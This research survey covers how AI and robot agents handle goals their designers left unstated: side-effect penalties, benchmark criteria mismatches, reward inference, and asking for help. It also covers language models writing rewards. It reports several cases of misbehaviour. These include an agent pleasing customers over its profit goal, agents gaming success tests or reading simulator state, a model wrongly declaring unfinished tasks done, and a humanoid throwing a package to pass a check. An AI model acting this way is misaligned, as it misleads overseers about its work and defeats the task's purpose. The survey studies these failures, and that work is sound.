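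It is easier to try handing over a business to a general-purpose language model, because it already has a lot of knowledge about shops and customers. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had one such model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Its job was to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers.

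The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up nearly all its customers. The agent's written instructions included the wider goal, but it often acted as if its goal were to please whoever was talking to it.

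In a second phase later that year, newer models, better tools and stricter procedures largely ended the losses. In some of the remaining mistakes, the agent missed requirements that its task implied but didn't state. It was willing to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until someone pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. It also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A human manager told only to make a profit would still be expected to obey both laws.

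Project Vend was a demonstration with a single shop and models that are now well out of date, so it gives little idea of how often a current model would make such mistakes. But it does show that an agent can have the right overall goal and still lack the judgment to pursue it or the limits that normally come with it.

### Can a penalty for side effects replace purpose?

Some researchers have looked for a rule that would protect the vase without anyone having to mention it, such as penalising the robot for changing its surroundings more than it needs to. Amodei and colleagues argue that this should work because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good. Side effects are also similar across tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

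The designer has to choose how to measure change. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, which counts how many possible future situations the robot has put out of reach, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. Breaking a vase rules out every future in which it is intact, and breaking a hundred vases rules out many more futures, so the penalty is larger. A simpler rule that penalises every irreversible action equally would not distinguish between the two.

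Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a more general measure, *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises actions that change how well the robot could pursue them. The new reward is

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

- R(s, a) is the original reward for taking action a in state s.
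- Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has five auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing, and two of them need an intact vase. Knocking the vase over reduces those two to 0, so the total changes by 20 out of 50, or 0.4. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' tests, the penalty is 0.67 × 0.4, or about 0.27. If the direct route earns 1 before the penalty and the detour earns 0.9 with no penalty, the robot scores 0.73 for going through the vase and 0.90 for going around it.

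The medical boxes show what this calculation leaves out.

| Situation | Score through the vase | Score around it | Robot's choice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boxes | 0.73 | 0.90 | Around | Around |
| Urgent boxes, but the reward ignores the deadline | 0.73 | 0.90 | Around | Through |
| Urgent boxes, and late delivery earns 0 | 0.73 | 0 | Through | Through |
| The same deadline, but the vase is sacred to the patients | 0.73 | 0 | Through | Unclear, perhaps around |

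The penalty is 0.27 in every row because the physical change is the same. In the second row, the patients wait while the robot protects a vase nobody cares about. In the last row, the robot breaks a vase that matters a great deal. The designer could protect the sacred vase by raising λ above 2.5, but the robot would then protect ordinary vases just as strictly. A large λ can also keep the robot from finishing its task. In the tests, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the episode and the agent could then no longer pursue the auxiliary goals.

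The choice of baseline can also cause problems. If the robot compares the room with its starting state, it has a reason to prevent other people's changes as well as its own. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. Comparing the room with how it would have been had the robot done nothing solves this, but can lead the robot to undo its own work. After earning a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, it may put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the robot.

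Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that this also removes the incentive for useful repairs. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door again does not cancel the penalty. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both undo an earlier action, but opening the door was only a means to an end, while saving the vase was the point of the task.

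Doing nothing isn't always safe either. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it, and a car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. A general penalty also does little to prevent harm that is easy to reverse. It would discourage a stowing robot from wedging a box of tea where nobody can get it out. But a book stored with its title facing the back of the bin is easy to turn round, so the penalty would be small, even though the next worker may not find the book.

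These methods are still useful. In small grid worlds, agents trained by Turner and colleagues avoided most of the tested side effects without a definition of what counted as one, and as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough. Their basic version failed a test in which the agent could disable its off-switch, because it compared effects only one step ahead. The aim was to keep mistakes correctable until the designer finds a better reward, not to replace the designer's judgment. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting λ during use to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, though someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

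### How often do instructions leave out the test?

Robot benchmarks can be used to measure gaps in instructions, because each task has both a written instruction and a program that tests whether the robot succeeded. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5, control simulated robots without access to those programs. They then examined 413 failed episodes from three benchmarks and assigned each a single cause.

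| Benchmark | Success rate | Failures examined | Criterion missing from the instruction | Criterion contradicts the instruction | Share of failures with either fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-Bench | 99.0% | 7 | 1 | 0 | 14% |
| LIBERO-PRO | 87.0% | 104 | 42 | 17 | 57% |
| RoboCasa365 | 39.4% | 302 | 36 | 2 | 13% |
| All three | | 413 | 79 | 19 | 24% |

In 14 episodes, the agent pulled a drawer out by 62 to 136 mm and stopped, but the test required more than 140 mm. How far the drawer should open depends on what it is being opened for. An opening of 62 mm may be enough to take out a spoon but too small to put in a saucepan.

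The 24% average combines very different results across benchmarks. On RoboCasa365, the agent more often failed because it ran out of time dealing with undocumented robot behaviour, made errors, or reached the robot's physical limits. On LIBERO-PRO, it could do most of what the tasks required, and mismatched criteria caused over half of the remaining failures. Faults in a specification may therefore account for a larger share of failures as agents get better at the physical task. These results come from one agent in simulation, and the researchers classified the failures using their own reading of transcripts and files.

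Success tests can also be wrong in the other direction. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for physical systems, cites an audit of seven simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs. One test counted a bottle knocked off a table as a bottle placed in a bin. After the auditors corrected the tests, instructions and starting positions, one method's success rate on a group of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, moving it from last place to first.

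Letting an agent read the success criteria may not make up for an incomplete instruction. Huang and colleagues tested an agent that built up a library of skills and notes over five rounds of practice. Reading the criteria gave the agent a large lead, but the lead came from 16 tasks whose original criteria disagreed with their instructions, and it vanished once the criteria matched the instructions. This suggests that the agent had learned to pass the test more than to do the task. On nine tasks where the criteria and instructions agreed, the agent succeeded 80.6% of the time after reading the criteria and 83.3% without reading them.

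Practice can reveal some unstated rules but not others. In a tower-building task, the blocks left over after a failed attempt revealed the rule, and the agent succeeded 20 times out of 20 whether or not it was given the criteria. In a button task, the robot had to press a blue button exactly twice, between two groups of presses on a red one. Failed attempts gave no sign of this rule, and the agent that saw only the results never discovered it.

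The agent also learned from the rewritten criteria on ten of the 16 tasks. It succeeded 65.0% of the time under those criteria and 13.5% under the original ones. On ten new tasks, with 200 attempts in total, the agent succeeded 80 times using the library built without access to any criteria, 71 times using the library built with them, and 65 times using an empty library.

Matching the instruction isn't always enough. In one pouring task, the original criteria required the robot to set the bottle upright when it finished. The rewritten criteria dropped this requirement, and the agent that read them stopped doing it. An instruction to pour doesn't cover what to do with the bottle afterwards, but most people would stand it up again, at least if there was anything left in it. The rewritten criteria fit the wording better, but the original ones are probably closer to what someone pouring a drink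 would want.

A benchmark designer can catch many mismatches by checking the instruction and the success test against each other. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) instructs a checking agent to match every condition in the test to a clause in the instruction, and every promised result to a measurement. If a reasonable way of carrying out the instruction would fail the test, the agent should remove the restriction or loosen its tolerance, or state the requirement in ordinary language if it is necessary. This check would have caught the drawer and button problems, but it wouldn't reveal something missing from both the instruction and the test, such as a vase.

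### How much of the missing purpose do current models supply?

There is a good case that common sense now fills most of the gaps in a task's specification. The agent tested by Chu and colleagues never saw a success test, yet missing or contradictory criteria accounted for only 98 failures in about 2,000 episodes (roughly 5%). In the tasks where Huang and colleagues found no disagreement, the agent learned as much from an ordinary instruction and a pass or fail result as from the full criteria.

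Other recent work suggests that execution is usually the bigger problem. *JustRUA* (2026) examined 21 tasks on which a GPT-6 robot agent scored below 50 out of 100. The prompt or the scoring seemed to be at fault in five of them. Eight involved a plan that didn't suit the arm, six involved collisions, and six involved slipping grasps. Revising the prompts raised the average score across the benchmark's first round only from 54.0 to 55.6.

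In *ICLWorld* (2026), models had to work out a rule from a demonstration, such as the colour order for loading four blocks into a box, and then apply it with a robot. GPT-6 Astra usually knew the rule even when it failed. It gave up in 76% of its failed runs and declared the task done in the other 24%. Claude Opus 5.5 declared the task done in 56% of its failed runs because it misjudged the final state in the camera images. Both models failed after they had understood the task, but wrongly declaring it done is worse for a warehouse than giving up, since nobody is told that the job is unfinished.

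One objection is that these tests mostly measure whether the robot reaches the requested result. Benchmark scenes rarely contain a vase, and if the robot breaks something the success test doesn't check, the episode still counts as a success. Chu and colleagues say that success does not establish safety, and their failed episodes included motions that would have hit the table. A 5% rate of mismatched criteria is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would harm something nobody had mentioned.

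Agents that are good at solving problems can also find solutions that the designer would not accept. Li and colleagues describe FAEA, a system in which a coding agent repeatedly calls a task's success function and revises its program. Its developers disqualified two solutions that had read the simulator's internal state or searched exhaustively. A program that reads the simulator's state would be useless in a warehouse even if it passed every test, because a physical robot can't look up the exact position of a jar.

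Current models thus seem fairly good at guessing what result a person wants from an ordinary instruction. There is much weaker evidence that they can infer unstated limits or handle unusual cases in which the purpose should override a normal habit. This fits the difference between missing goals and missing constraints in *AM-Bench*.

Designers can easily provide some of this information by giving a reason along with the required result, which leaves the agent less to infer from other evidence. "Put the tea in bin 14, where a colleague will have to find it by sight next week" rules out hiding the box behind three others, without a separate rule about visibility. But it doesn't limit how hard the robot may press on the jar next to the box. For that, the robot still needs either a force limit or a general disposition to protect goods that aren't covered by the instruction.

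## Can an agent infer what its designer meant?

When a manager tells a worker to move boxes, the worker infers the requirements that the manager left unstated. Researchers have tried to give robots a statistical substitute for this ability by treating whatever people write, do or leave behind as evidence of what they want.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* treats a written reward as good evidence of what the designer wants in the situations she had in mind, but as almost no evidence about anything they didn't contain. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a particular reward if it leads to behaviour that she would truly value in the training environment. The probability that her true reward is w is then

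P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

- w̃ is the written reward, expressed as a list of weights, such as points per metre on each type of floor.
- M̃ is the training environment that the designer had in mind.
- P(w) is the probability of w before the robot considers the written reward.
- φ̃ describes the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃, such as the metres driven on each floor, so wᵀφ̃ is the value of that behaviour if w is the true reward.
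- β is how good the robot assumes the designer to be at writing rewards. If β is 0, the written reward tells it nothing.
- Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · wᵀφ) over all the rewards she could have written, where φ is the behaviour each would produce.

Suppose a robot in the training warehouse can reach a packing station over 10 metres of concrete or over 6 metres of rubber matting where people stand. The designer writes a reward of −1 point per metre on concrete, −3 on matting and −1 on anything else. She has never thought about steel grating. The robot considers three possible true rewards, equally likely at first, and assumes she could have written any of them.

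| Possible true reward | Concrete | Matting | Grating | Best route in training | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | −1 | −3 | −1 | Concrete | 49% |
| Grating is harmful | −1 | −3 | −20 | Concrete | 49% |
| Matting is fine | −1 | −1 | −1 | Matting | 2% |

The last column uses β = 1. If matting were fine, the matting route would be worth 4 points more than the concrete one, and the designer would have been e⁴ (about 55) times as likely to write the third reward as the first. Her actual choice makes the third reward improbable, but it can't distinguish between the first two, which lead to the same route in any building without grating.

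Now the robot moves to a warehouse where it can cross 8 metres of grating or drive 12 metres on concrete. A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the grating, for −8 points instead of −12. A cautious planner gives each route its lowest score under any of the possible rewards. The grating gets −160 and the concrete −12, so the planner chooses the concrete. Averaging over the possible rewards would protect the robot less. If there were only a 2% chance that grating is harmful, the average score for crossing it would be about −11, and the robot would cross.

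Worst-case planning needs a common reference point for comparing scores under different rewards. Adding 200 points to every route under the "harmful" reward wouldn't change which route scores highest, but the scores would become 40 and 188. That reward would no longer be the worst case, so the robot would cross the grating. *Inverse Reward Design* therefore compares each score with a reference. Of the three references tested, the behaviour that the written reward produced in training worked best.

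In the experiments, a simulated robot learned about dirt and grass, and was then tested on new maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The cautious planner entered the lava less often than a literal one. It also did better when two sensors disagreed about the new terrain after always agreeing in training, because it headed for a target that both recognised. It did less well when the reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

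The researchers chose the written rewards themselves, so the experiments don't show how well the central assumption describes real designers. The robot must also know what the training environment contained, and it must consider at least one reward close to the true one. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. In a warehouse where new products keep arriving, a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would leave a lot of work undone.

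### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

*Inverse reinforcement learning* applies similar reasoning to demonstrations. It searches for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour nearly the best available. A common version assumes that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they usually avoid serious mistakes but choose almost at random between options of similar value. Demonstrations can reveal care that people take without mentioning it, but they can't show what a person would do in situations that never came up. One movement can also have several explanations. A worker who walks around the matting may be avoiding the people on it or the edge that catches the trolley's wheels.

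Comparisons let people judge behaviour that they couldn't perform themselves, but each answer shows only which attempt was better, not why or by how much. Wan and colleagues describe a richer alternative called *reward sketching*, in which a person draws a curve from 0 to 1 along a video to show how far the task has progressed. Both methods miss what the viewer can't see, as in OpenAI's experiment where a hand only appeared to hold an object.

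Corrections concentrate people's effort on the situations where the robot goes wrong. In HG-DAgger, another system in the survey, a driver takes over when a self-driving car enters an unsafe state, and the car learns from the driver's actions. The system also uses the policy's uncertainty at the moments of takeover to set a threshold for flagging similar states later. A lack of correction is harder to interpret, because the supervisor may have approved of the behaviour or not noticed it. ThriftyDAgger reduces the need to watch constantly by having the robot request help when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a fixed limit on interventions.

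### What a room reveals about the people who use it

People also leave evidence behind without meaning to. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that a robot usually arrives in a place that people have already arranged to suit themselves. Their method considers every history that could have led to the room's present state s₀, and looks for the preferences θ that make this state most likely:

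p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), summed over all histories that end in s₀

Suppose a person who doesn't care about a vase would knock it over on one crossing of the room in ten, and a person who does care would do so on one in 1,000. After 50 crossings, the vase would have a 0.5% chance of being intact in the first case and a 95% chance in the second. An intact vase is therefore about 185 times as likely if the person cares. If the vase stands where nobody walks, it survives either way, so its condition is not evidence of whether the person cares.

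Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others in small simulated worlds. In each, the written reward left out something that mattered.

| Situation | Written reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A toy train that moves by itself | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
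| Apples to harvest, with no written reward at all | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A train that needs a battery nobody mentioned | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A vase far from the person's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalized for any change broke the train to stop it from moving. In the battery case, both penalties discouraged the robot from using up a battery. The room contained a running train and one battery fewer than before, which suggested that its owner wanted the train to run. The failure in the last row disappeared when the robot did not know where the person had started, because it then considered routes that passed the vase.

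These worlds were tiny, and the robot was given an exact model of how they worked and a list of the features that might matter. Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced that built-in knowledge with learned models in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). Their method reproduced a simulated movement skill from a single observed state.

In a warehouse, rows of books with their titles facing out would be good evidence of Amazon's etiquette rule. But a bin also contains things nobody wanted, such as a crushed box that someone pushed to the back. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred preferences usually favour leaving the room as it is, which conflicts with any task that changes the room. They also acknowledge that the robot may carry out an inferred task instead of the one its user requested.

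### When should the robot ask?

A robot that can't settle a question from the evidence can ask a person, but it would be useless if it asked constantly. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, which uses a statistical method called *conformal prediction* to decide when to ask.

1. The researchers collect N example situations, usually 400, and label the correct next step in each.
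2. For each example, a language model proposes four possible steps. Software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The researchers record 1 minus the confidence in the correct option, and sort these numbers from lowest to highest.
4. They choose an acceptable error rate ε and take the number at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
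5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, q is the 341st number. Suppose q is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model gives bin 14 a confidence of 0.5 and bin 15 a confidence of 0.3, the robot asks which one the person meant. If bin 14 gets 0.9, the robot goes ahead.

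The new situation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted order, so the correct option stays in the set at least 85% of the time. If the person then picks it, the robot completes at least 85% of its tasks. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter threshold so that this guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular examples collected. For tasks with several steps, it calibrates on the lowest confidence in the sequence.

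The guarantee holds even if the language model's confidence is inaccurate, because a poor model just produces larger sets and more questions. But it requires that new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, that the person answers correctly, that the model's text input fully describes the scene, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step.

The error rate is also an average, so a robot could meet its target while choosing wrongly every time it handled some rare kind of item. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as misplacing a sweet. With 400 examples, the method has to keep every option if the target error rate is below 1 in 401, because the required position would lie beyond the end of the list.

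Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of 50 trials, against 38% for a robot that never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. That was less often than a simpler rule tuned to plan equally well, which asked at 72% of steps and in every trial. But a stowing robot that needed help on 92% of its items would still keep a person busy full-time.

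Later work has tested or relaxed several of these assumptions. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, each pairing an ambiguous instruction with a clear one. They used these to test KnowNo and similar methods with models that are now old, such as GPT-4. In most cases, the agent either always asked for help or never did. Asking the model to label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" often worked better than conformal prediction. Yet when they ran KnowNo on its original, simpler tasks, their results were consistent with the original ones. Conformal prediction can control the error rate, but it can't make the questions useful if the model is equally confident about clear and ambiguous instructions.

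Ivanova and colleagues also argue that a robot should always ask about gaps that involve personal preference, such as which mug to use, but should rarely need to ask about gaps that common sense can fill, such as whether to wash the vegetables for a salad.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that the robot needs help less often. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) adds dialogue to a policy that controls the arm directly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo does not account for users giving wrong answers, and tries to generate questions that are easier to answer.

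Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can do whatever it chooses. Their system samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then compares them with the instruction, and "none of the above" is always an option. If several results remain plausible, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and correct it.

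Yuan and colleagues first have the model list what the user might have meant, to make it less overconfident. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", it has to consider both left-handed and right-handed users, even if every sampled movement goes to the right. With 20 trials per condition, asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, or three trials, over a version that didn't ask. Learning from the corrections added another 15 points.

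### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

These inferences all assume something about how well people's behaviour reflects their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which covers everything that turns wishes into actions, including skill, habit and bias. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward, there is some planner that would produce that policy from that reward.

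Imagine a worker who stows 95% of books with their titles facing out and the rest backwards.

| What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| Every title facing out | Competently, with occasional slips |
| Exactly the arrangement she produces, backward books included | Perfectly |
| Every title hidden | By reliably choosing actions that work against her goal |
| Nothing | By following fixed habits |

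All four rows predict the same behaviour, so more observation can't show which one is correct, though it can show what a person does about a vase that nobody has yet walked past. Even a robot that could predict her every action in every situation would have no grounds for choosing a row. The choice still matters, because a robot that adopted the third row would turn all the books around.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, which is how scientists usually break such ties, fails too. The second and fourth rows require little more than a record of what she does, while the first must also specify which of her actions are slips. The third is about as simple as the first, since it reverses both the goal and the planner. They prove that the strange explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable language for measuring simplicity. They conjecture,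 but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex, citing evidence of how varied and irregular human biases are.

A robot may be able to infer what its designer meant if the designer builds in assumptions that go beyond what it observes. People must share such assumptions, since they constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. *Inverse Reward Design* assumes that designers write suitable rewards for the situations they consider. Another assumption, noisy rationality, treats mistakes as random, so it fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If every worker overfills the bins at the end of a shift, the robot may conclude that they like overfilled bins.

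Another reply is to learn people's biases from data, the subject of *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Armstrong and Mindermann describe one promising attempt, which still starts by assuming that a person is noisily rational, then adapts to any systematic irrationality.

Known biases can even help an agent infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so her behavior reveals no preference between them. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. A robot that knows about this optimism learns more from her than from the rational person.

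For most warehouse work, the objection is less serious than it sounds. Almost everyone would agree that a crushed box is a mistake, and a model trained on people's writing has probably learned many such judgments. The objection matters more when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. A fast worker's rough handling could be carelessness or a trade-off her manager accepts, and recordings of her work won't show which.

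### Adjusting the task description to fit demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning typically needs tens or hundreds of demonstrations. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) uses three to ten, because its method, Demo2Reward, starts from a vision-language model that already encodes a lot of information about objects and tasks. Demo2Reward leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the task description that the model uses to evaluate success.

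They cut each demonstration into clips that all begin at the start and end at successive moments, and people's labels indicate whether the task is complete by the end of each clip. One model judges the clips using the current description. A second model sees some of the errors and proposes a new description, which replaces the old one if it scores higher on

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

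The weight is small because a policy in training can learn to exploit false successes. But this means that a description that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely recovers from one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search ten times and keep the best result.

In a task where a simulated robot moves a can, the judge accepted 26.1% of unfinished clips when given the original description. With the optimised description it accepted none, but the share of finished clips it accepted fell from 100% to 68.8%. These figures come from the same three demonstrations that guided the search, so the training results are better evidence. In simulation, the new descriptions raised policies' success rates by up to 40% compared with the unoptimised judge. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the gain was 20% after about 100 practice episodes,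 and the policy did about as well as one trained with a hand-written success test.

The improved descriptions mostly add visible details, such as the colour and shape of a part, or which small misalignments to ignore. Some are wrong about the scene but still work with the judge. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because of how it looks next to the gripper. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that such a description might stop working if the camera moved.

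The choice of examples also limits what the method can infer. Its only examples of failure are unfinished moments in successful demonstrations, so the judge learns to distinguish tea that is in the bin from tea that isn't there yet. But careful demonstrators don't crush boxes, so nothing in the demonstrations leads the search to add "and the box is undamaged" unless someone also records a few crushed boxes and labels them as failures.

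## Can a language model write the reward and the success test?

Demo2Reward uses a model to reword the question a judge answers. Other systems have a language model write the entire reward function as code, and sometimes the success test too. Designers have good reason to want this, because many of the trained people Booth and colleagues studied did badly when they tuned rewards by hand.

### Eureka's loop

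Most of these systems build on a method from 2023. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 to design rewards for simulated robots:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without the existing reward.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions as Python programs.
3. The system trains a policy on each candidate and scores the policy with a separate success measure.
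4. Software reports in text how the success measure and each term of the best reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 uses the report to write 16 new candidates based on that reward.

With five rounds per search and five searches per task, this comes to 400 candidate rewards for each task.

The text report shows GPT-4 which part of a reward to change. Suppose a reward for stowing tea has one term for approaching the bin and another for gentle contact. If the first term rises during training while the second stays at zero, the second needs a different weight or formula. The success rate alone would not show this. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the success measure, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

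Eureka's rewards matched or beat the benchmarks' expert-written rewards on 24 of 29 tasks (83%). The average normalised improvement was 52%. The human rewards had an advantage because researchers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for them. But Eureka could test hundreds of candidate rewards against the same measure later used for the comparison.

The people who built the benchmarks, not GPT-4, wrote the success measure for each task. Eureka used these measures to rank GPT-4's candidate reward functions, so the result shows that a model can write a good reward function for a goal that a person has defined.

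Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the success measure may not match what people want. In a separate test, a person replaced the automatic report with written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. A large majority of 20 viewers preferred the resulting gait, which was slightly slower but more stable.

### What does repeated revision improve?

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods of this kind, with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, writing the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve led on three of the four groups of tasks, but few other differences were clear. The paper also tests 30 design choices separately. Only four clearly helped, and these were simple, such as summarising the feedback.

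The researchers also used the EPIC distance to compare each round's best reward with the benchmark's hand-written one. Across the 40 combinations of four methods and ten manipulation tasks, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. Revision can therefore improve the trained policy without bringing the reward closer to the hand-written one.

### One author for the exam and the marking scheme

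*Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025) describes ARCHIE, a system in which GPT-4 writes a success test and a failure test as well as the reward, in a single attempt rather than a loop. A policy then trains on them in simulation. The ten tasks, for a two-armed ABB YuMi robot, include stacking cubes, lowering a vial into a centrifuge and passing a box between grippers.

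Turcato and colleagues fix one part of the reward themselves. An episode that passes the success test earns a final bonus of

10 · T · max(B, 1)

Here T is the maximum number of steps (1,000), and B is the sum of the positive reward terms at that moment. The bonus is therefore at least 10,000, so the robot gains little by collecting small rewards instead of finishing. In three simple simulated tasks, policies learned much more consistently with this rule than with rewards that GPT-4 structured freely.

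The rule also makes the robot's behavior depend almost entirely on the success test. If a warehouse added a penalty of 100 for crushing a box, avoiding the damage would add no more to the robot's expected reward than raising its chance of passing by one percentage point (ignoring discounting). To protect the box reliably, the designer would have to include damage in that test.

ARCHIE's policies made progress on all ten tasks and reached high success rates on most. Programs that GPT-4 wrote to directly control the robot solved none of them. Turcato and colleagues demonstrated some policies on a real YuMi but give no success rates there. They describe no independent test for the simulated results, so those rates presumably come from GPT-4's own success tests.

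The user's description already included success and failure conditions with distances, such as two cubes ending up less than 4 cm apart, so GPT-4 did not have to work them out from a bare instruction. The published programs show that it still made some mistakes when translating these conditions into code.

| Task | What the user asked for | What the published code does |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a vial into a centrifuge | The vial is low enough and both fingers still touch it | Passes only if the vial is low enough and a failure condition holds, such as a finger losing contact |
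| Lift a vial out of its carrier | Avoid touching the carrier | Never checks for contact with the carrier |
| Slide a tower of two cubes | Avoid touching the upper cube | Never checks for contact with the upper cube |
| Pass a box between grippers | Fail if the grippers are over 0.4 m apart | Measures from the box to the right gripper instead |

The centrifuge program negates its failure check twice, so it requires the failure it was supposed to rule out. If the experiments used the published version, the success rate for this task is based on the wrong episodes. A rising training curve would not reveal the mistake, because the policy would learn to pass the faulty test.

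The user mentioned the two missing contact rules in the instruction but left them out of the explicit success and failure conditions, and GPT-4 put them in neither the reward nor the tests. A robot could bump the carrier on every attempt and still score 100%. When one model writes both the reward and the test, it can leave the same rule out of both, and the omission then doesn't show up in the score.

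### Reaching the goal in the wrong way

Even a correct success test may not check how the robot reached the goal. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which a simulated humanoid must walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to its destination. Eureka's loop, which ranks policies by success rate, produced a humanoid that threw the package. The throw passed the benchmark's test, which checks only where the package ends up.

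In the Reward Design Agent (RDA), GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward term for each. After training, GPT-5 receives videos of the policies, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and describes what went wrong. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 then uses this feedback to revise the subtasks and the reward code.

In one round, the humanoid pushed the package with its torso. GPT-5 detected the weak hand contact and changed the code so that moving the package earned no reward unless both hands were touching it. Early in the search, the policy had a 100% success rate but scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. Later rounds raised that score to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

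Lee and colleagues ran Eureka with GPT-5 as well to compare the methods. A different model, GPT-4.1, used video to rate how closely each policy followed the instruction.

| | RDA | Eureka |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks: following the instruction | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks: success rate | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 4 humanoid tasks: following the instruction | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 4 humanoid tasks: success rate | 0.42 | 0.52 |

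On the humanoid tasks, each method did better on the kind of measure it used to choose rewards. Another test, on two tasks, suggests that video analysis matters most. Adding it to a version of Eureka raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82 and the success rate from 0.55 to 0.83.

The instruction scores may overstate RDA's performance, because a vision-language model guided its search and a related model graded the result. If both models miss the same fault, the score won't reflect it. The method also depends on someone describing the right behaviour. The humanoid benchmark had no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own, including the words "maintain contact". If a warehouse operator specified only that the package must reach its destination, RDA would have less basis for rejecting a throw.

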